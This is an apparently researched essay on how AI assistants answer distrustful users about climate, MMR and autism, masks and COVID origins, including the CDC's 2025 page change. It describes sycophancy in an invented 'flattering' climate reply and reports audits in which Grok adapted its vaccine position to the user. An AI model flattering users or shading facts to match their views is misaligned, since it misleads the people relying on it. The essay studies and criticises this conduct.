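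No published experiment appears to have tested an assistant's receptive wording on people selected for their distrust of scientists or health agencies. They might appreciate it most, since they often expect to be dismissed, or they might see it as a sales technique. A stock phrase such as "I hear your concern" could easily confirm that suspicion if the assistant used it in every disagreement.

A test that varied only the wording might find just a small improvement for assistants that already write receptively, as Isley's experiment did for AI replies.

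### One climate reply, written three ways

In this invented example, a user writes that the climate has always changed, asks whether the sun is causing it this time, and adds that scientists get grants for blaming people. Each column below is a complete reply, read from top to bottom. The condescending and receptive replies make the same factual claims.

| Part of the reply | Flattering | Condescending | Receptive |
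|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "You're asking what most people are afraid to ask." | "Great question! Many people blame the sun because the truth frightens them." | "The sun is a sensible thing to check." |
| Answer | "It could well be the main cause, and scientists still disagree about it." | "It isn't the main cause of the warming since the 1970s. Greenhouse gases are, mostly from burning fossil fuels." | "It isn't the main cause of the warming since the 1970s. Greenhouse gases are, mostly from burning fossil fuels." |
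| Past climates | "The climate changed long before people burned coal, so your instincts are sound." | "Yes, the climate changed long before people burned coal, but this is where people get confused." | "You're right that the climate changed long before people burned coal." |
| Evidence | None | "I'll keep this simple. The sun may have added a little to the warming early last century. But satellites have tracked its output since the late 1970s and found no rise that could explain the warming since then. The lower atmosphere has also warmed while the layer above it has cooled, and a brighter sun would have warmed both." | "The sun may have added a little to the warming early last century. But satellites have tracked its output since the late 1970s and found no rise that could explain the warming since then. The lower atmosphere has also warmed while the layer above it has cooled, and a brighter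 sun would have warmed both." |
| Grants | "You're also right to follow the money, because scientists do depend on grants." | "Scientists do depend on grants, but the satellite records are public, so please educate yourself. We all have a duty to protect the planet." | "Scientists do depend on grants, so it's fair to want evidence you can examine yourself. The satellite records are public." |

The flattering reply is misleading even though some of its statements are true. The climate did change before people burned coal, and scientists do depend on grants. The assistant uses those facts to support a false answer and leaves out the measurements that contradict it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly describes sycophancy as a bias in what information people see.

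In the condescending reply, the assistant is accurate, but it praises the user for asking, guesses at their fears, says it will keep things simple and ends by bringing up a moral duty the user didn't ask about. The phrase "Please educate yourself" makes a useful offer of evidence insulting.

In the receptive reply, the assistant agrees with the user about past climates and grants, and acknowledges that the sun was worth checking. It uses positive wording, telling the user what they can examine instead of what they have failed to learn. Both accurate replies include the hedge about the early twentieth century because the uncertainty is real, and removing it to sound firmer would make them less accurate.

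A developer could check for flattery by adapting Isley's comparison and having someone who accepts the scientific consensus ask the same assistant whether the sun is causing the warming. The assistant might leave out the remarks about grants and past climates, since this user has not raised them, but the answer and the evidence should stay the same.

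## What to say when official bodies, past errors and the evidence diverge

Until November 2025, an assistant that quoted the CDC on vaccines and autism also gave the answer the research supported. On November 19 the CDC reversed its position, although the research had not changed. An assistant now has to decide whether to follow the CDC or the research.

### How the CDC's page changed

The agency's wording had already become firmer. In a copy archived in 2008, CDC's *Research on Vaccines & Autism* presented its conclusion as "the weight of the evidence", acknowledged that some parents were worried, and said that research was continuing. By 2015 the agency had a page titled *Vaccines Do Not Cause Autism*. More studies had appeared by then, but the new title did not indicate how strong they were.

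In the November 2025 version of its web page on vaccines and autism, the CDC calls "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim". It argues that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines, and accuses health authorities of ignoring studies that support one. Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025) reports that the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed on the page with an asterisk. In a note, the CDC explained that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate health committee.

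POZ reported that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the New York Times he had personally ordered the change. Debra Houry, who had resigned from a senior post at the CDC that August, spoke to several of its scientists, and none had known about the change. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which quoted her, noted that the page cited no new research.

Medical societies and autism organisations objected at once. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics cited more than 40 studies covering 5.6 million people (Kekatos, 2025, *CDC webpage says link between autism and vaccines has been ignored*). Autism and disability organisations called the new wording false in a joint statement (AUCD, 2025, *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page*). Two days later, other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still carried statements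 denying any link, according to HealthDay (2025), so an assistant searching government websites could have found either answer.

The CDC edited its *Autism and Vaccines* page again in 2026. *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that Senator Cassidy was satisfied enough to back the nominee for CDC director, although the page's main claim remained. In early September, the page still had the "not an evidence-based claim" wording, and the asterisk now led to a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism.

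On August 10, President Trump, who had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, released an order to reduce the number recommended. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research into the causes of autism had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link to vaccines. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians no longer send families to the CDC for information, and that some have started writing their own.

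### What the research supports

The CDC concedes more about the MMR vaccine, which the parent asked about, than its headline suggests. It acknowledges that official reviews found no association between MMR and autism, with a high strength of evidence. But it objects that many of the studies had serious flaws, that all were observational, and that they could have missed a small group of vulnerable children.

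One of the largest studies shows how big an effect those objections could still allow. Danish researchers followed more than 650,000 children, of whom about 6,500 were diagnosed with autism (KEYT, 2025). They found no significant difference in diagnoses between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not, even among those with an autistic sibling. In the published paper, the diagnosis rate was 7% lower among vaccinated children, with a plausible range from 15% lower to 2% higher. Since about one child in 100 was diagnosed, a 2% increase would mean roughly two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 children.

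The CDC is right that studies have not ruled out every possible effect, but no study of any product could do so. CBS News reported that Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation made this point and added that a "mountain of studies" exonerates vaccines. If failing to rule out every effect were a good reason to withhold a conclusion, the CDC could not call any food or medicine harmless.

The agency has a better argument about some vaccines that babies receive in their first months. Reviews in 2012, 2014 and 2021 found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and DTaP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The reviewers reached this conclusion because they found hardly any usable studies, not because they found signs of harm. In 2012 they found only one study of DTaP and autism. That study reported an association, but it relied on a system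 to which anyone can report a suspected side effect, and it had no unvaccinated children for comparison.

The CDC concludes from this that no studies support the claim that infant vaccines do not cause autism. This conclusion goes too far. In a 2013 study cited on the agency's old page, its own researchers found that children with autism had not received more antigens, the parts of a vaccine that provoke an immune response, than other children. The CDC also mentions a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, but it focuses on one supplementary result, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium among children born in certain years. Researchers who examine dozens of conditions in several age groups will find a few such results by chance.

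"Vaccines do not cause autism" therefore covers several claims, and researchers have tested some much more directly than others. If an assistant treats them as equally well tested, a parent who finds the DTaP reviews on the CDC's page may discover the error.

Small inaccuracies carry the same risk. In the reply about vaccines and autism that Bhattacharjee and colleagues approve, the assistant says the original study was "retracted for fraud". The Lancet retracted that 1998 study of 12 children in 2010, but its notice cited false statements about how the researchers had recruited the children and about ethical approval. The BMJ, another medical journal, called the study fraudulent the following year. A suspicious reader who looked up the notice might wonder what else the assistant had altered. Discrediting the paper also removes only one reason to believe in a link, and a parent still needs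 to hear about the studies that looked for one and found none.

### Following the agency or following the research

An assistant with the rule "follow the CDC" would have changed its answer about MMR overnight in November 2025, whereas one with the rule "follow the research" would have had no reason to. A developer could replace the CDC with another authority, such as the World Health Organization, but would have to justify the choice, and the best justification is that the other authority follows the evidence more closely.

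Nobody appears to have published a comparison of assistants' answers just before and just after the change. The closest test is an audit of vaccine safety answers, reported by Timoneda in September 2026, which scored 5,400 answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (vaccines are safe and effective). When the simulated user gave no opinion, GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma averaged between 9.62 and 10, while Claude averaged 8.44. Claude averaged 9.87 or higher with every type of user who stated a view, including strong sceptics. DeepSeek fell to 8.67 with moderate sceptics, and Grok adapted its position to the user.

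Most of these assistants had evidently not adopted the CDC's doubts, but the questions were about safety in general. The scores also measure only the position an assistant took, so it could earn a 10 either by naming agencies or by describing studies.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) tested more directly whether authority can move a model. The researchers gave models claims that conflicted with their views, including the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, in 16 combinations of authority and evidence. On the group of claims that included vaccines and 5G, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, shifted only mildly, and only when both the authority and the evidence were strong. Meta's Llama was more easily influenced by anti-establishment framing on widely debated topics. Because the researchers supplied the claims, the experiment does not show what an assistant does when it finds the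 CDC's page by searching.

Informal tests add a little evidence. In *Updated*, a Wichita Liberty post written with Claude's help, a blogger evaluated the new page and sided with the research. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong.

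Many Americans who doubt the agencies still trust the scientists who work there. In a 2026 poll by KFF, only 38% of Americans were confident that federal health agencies base their decisions on science, and 34% were confident that they act independently. Both figures were below half among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But 67% were confident in the agencies' career scientists. An assistant that writes "the CDC says" obscures that distinction, because the phrase could refer to a study by the agency's researchers or to an instruction from the health secretary.

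A parent who has distrusted the agencies since the pandemic might welcome the new page as an admission, because in it the CDC states that federal agencies had spread the old message "to prevent vaccine hesitancy". Another parent might regard the new page as propaganda. An assistant can tell both parents what the studies found, who changed the page, and that no new research prompted the change.

### Two cases in which officials were too certain

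Users who distrust an agency often have a particular mistake in mind, so an assistant that acknowledges the agency's errors without naming them may not help much. In one conversation from *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of exchanges with Grok on X, Grok cited CDC data on thimerosal, a mercury-based vaccine preservative, and the user asked whether the CDC was reliable. Grok replied that the agency had a strong record but was "not flawless", and mentioned inconsistent messages during the pandemic. It gave no examples, so the user could not tell whether those messages had any bearing on thimerosal.

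Mask advice is a good example for an assistant to cite. On February 29, 2020, US Surgeon General Jerome Adams urged the public on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying they were "NOT effective" at preventing ordinary people from catching the coronavirus and warning that shortages would endanger health workers. On April 3, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for the public.

The research in February did not show that masks were "not effective". Most trials of masks outside hospitals had studied influenza, and they were generally small, with many participants wearing their masks irregularly. Together they showed no clear benefit but could not rule out a useful one. Adams could have told people that nobody knew how well masks would protect them, and that hospitals needed the masks more. By April there was stronger evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, which was a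 good reason to change the advice.

Officials later erred in the other direction. In September 2020, CDC director Robert Redfield told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine. In a trial with about 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, promoting surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by about 11%, while promoting cloth masks had no clear effect.

Scientists themselves made some of the boldest statements about the origin of COVID-19. In The Lancet in February 2020, a group of 27 condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The next month, five virologists wrote in Nature Medicine that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. In 2021 an international team convened by the World Health Organization, working with Chinese scientists, judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".

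The virologists had the virus's genome, which gave good reasons to doubt that anyone had deliberately engineered it. The genome could reveal much less about whether a researcher had caught a natural virus while collecting or studying samples. Peter Daszak, who organised the Lancet statement, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, an interest the statement did not disclose. The journal published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. Messages released in 2023 showed that some of the virologists had been less certain in private than in public.

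The World Health Organization's director-general was more careful than the team, saying in 2021 that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation. Later studies strengthened the case for an animal origin by showing that the earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan. In June 2025 the organisation's advisers concluded that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but they could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared. By then the White House had put up a web page presenting the leak as the true origin, although the CIA had only "low confidence" in that conclusion.

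An assistant can concede these mistakes, and the parent's other fair points, without weakening its answer about MMR. Officials were judging masks after a few weeks of experience with a new virus, while researchers in several countries have studied MMR and autism for more than 25 years.

### What candour costs and what it protects

Admitting drawbacks can make people less willing to follow advice but more willing to trust the adviser. In 2021, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Some descriptions were open about its good features, some about its bad ones, and some were vague and reassuring.

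Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers measured immediate reactions to written messages, so they could not show whether the extra trust would lead to more vaccination later.

Humility seems to help scientists too. Jonah Koetke and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 2,034 participants. When they described a scientist as intellectually humble, meaning willing to admit gaps in knowledge and to change their mind, participants found the scientist more trustworthy and believed the research more. This held across medicine, psychology and climate science. The results were less consistent when the team tested ways for scientists to convey humility in their own words, rather than having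 someone else describe them as humble.

How a speaker expresses doubt also affects trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC's news website. Giving a number with a range, such as an unemployment figure with its upper and lower limits, reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly. Saying in words that the figure was uncertain reduced trust more. Readers told only that "there is some uncertainty" have to guess how large it is.

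*Understanding and Shaping Trust in Science* (Chaplin, 2026), a doctoral thesis with three experiments, found that describing research as highly uncertain had no overall effect on trust in science, but lowered stated trust among participants who knew less about how science works. That is a reason to explain what a limitation means instead of just listing it.

Fewer studies have examined doubt expressed by language models. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some of them with answers from an AI search tool. When the tool began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, and they got more questions right because they followed fewer of its mistakes. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident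 in a model's answers even when those answers were no more accurate.

If an assistant opened its answer about MMR with "I'm not sure, but", it would probably lower the parent's trust in a correct answer. If it buried the answer in six paragraphs about study design, the parent might become more confident in it than the evidence justified. None of these experiments selected people who distrust scientists, so the size of each effect on this parent is a guess.

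### How to state the strength of the evidence

The experiments and the history of the CDC's page suggest that an answer should state the exact claim, the kind and strength of the evidence, what would change the conclusion, and where officials differ from the research. The table applies this to the three disputes.

| | MMR and autism | Masks in public | Origin of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | Encouraging people to wear masks reduces infections | The virus spread to people from animals, not from a laboratory |
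| Evidence | Strong: large observational studies in several countries agree | Limited: few large trials, with modest or unclear benefits | Incomplete: early cases point to a market, but nobody has found the infected animal |
| What would change the conclusion | Several large, careful studies finding more autism among vaccinated children | Large trials with consistent mask use and a clear result either way | Records showing that a laboratory had the virus before the outbreak |
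| Where officials differ | The CDC calls the broader claim about all vaccines "not evidence-based" | US officials were too negative in February 2020 and too positive that September | World Health Organization advisers favour animals; the White House presents a leak as fact |

Stating the exact claim keeps an argument about MMR from turning into one about every vaccine. Describing the kind of evidence, rather than counting studies, lets the user judge it, because 40 studies with the same flaw would be no better than one. Naming a result that would change the conclusion addresses the suspicion that the assistant would answer "No" whatever researchers found, but only if that result could realistically occur.

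In this invented reply to the parent's objection, the assistant covers all four:

"No, the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, and you don't have to take an agency's word for it. Danish researchers followed more than 650,000 children and found that autism was no more common among those who had the vaccine, even if they had an autistic sibling. A government institute ran the study, partly with money from the foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which doesn't make this vaccine. The researchers couldn't assign vaccines at random, so other differences between families might have affected the result, but studies in other countries agree. If several studies this careful found more autism among vaccinated children, I'd change my answer. The CDC's website now casts doubt on this for vaccines in general. The health secretary ordered that change in 2025, and the page cited no new research.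 What first made you worry about it?"

The reply takes under a minute to read. It discloses an awkward fact about funding, states the study's main weakness and explains why that weakness matters less than it might. A parent who then asks about DTaP should get a different answer: researchers have studied whether that vaccine is linked to autism much less directly, but the related evidence gives no good reason to suspect a link. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but apparently not the whole approach on distrustful users.

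### When others exploit admitted doubt

People who want to discredit a finding can quote the admission and leave out the rest. A tobacco company executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and the CDC's new page uses the same method, presenting limitations that careful reviewers had recorded as reasons to withhold a conclusion. If an assistant volunteers the weaknesses of the Danish study, people may share a screenshot of that part alone. Petersen's results show that candour can also do immediate harm, in this case perhaps by leading someone to miss a vaccination.

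Keeping quiet about the gap in the DTaP research is risky too, because the parent can find it on the CDC's page. It is safer to state each doubt along with how large the effect could be. "Studies can't rule out an effect" is easier to exploit than "if there is an effect on the overall rate, it is probably smaller than two extra diagnoses in 10,000 children", because anyone who quotes the second sentence also quotes how small the possible effect is. A hostile editor can still cut that sentence in half, so the limit should come before the admission where the grammar allows.

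### Whether mentioning weak claims gives them too much space

Reporting the CDC's position next to the research could make a settled question look open. In a 2016 study by Derek Koehler, participants saw how many experts were on each side of various questions, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling which questions experts nearly agreed on and which they disputed, even though they had seen the correct figures.

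The objection is a good reason not to quote the CDC's arguments at length, which developers' rules against false balance already discourage. It is a weaker reason to leave out the CDC's position entirely, because a US parent will probably come across the CDC's page, and the agency's advice can affect which vaccines doctors offer. One or two sentences on what the agency claims, and why that does not change the answer, will usually be enough. If the parent asks for the agency's full case, the assistant should set it out accurately and respond to each point, including the one about DTaP, on which the agency is partly right.

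An assistant need not mention claims that the user has not raised and is unlikely to encounter. It should properly explain both the natural-origin and laboratory hypotheses for COVID-19, because the evidence has not settled the matter. An assistant that dismissed the laboratory hypothesis in a single sentence would repeat the mistake of the virologists who dismissed it in 2020.
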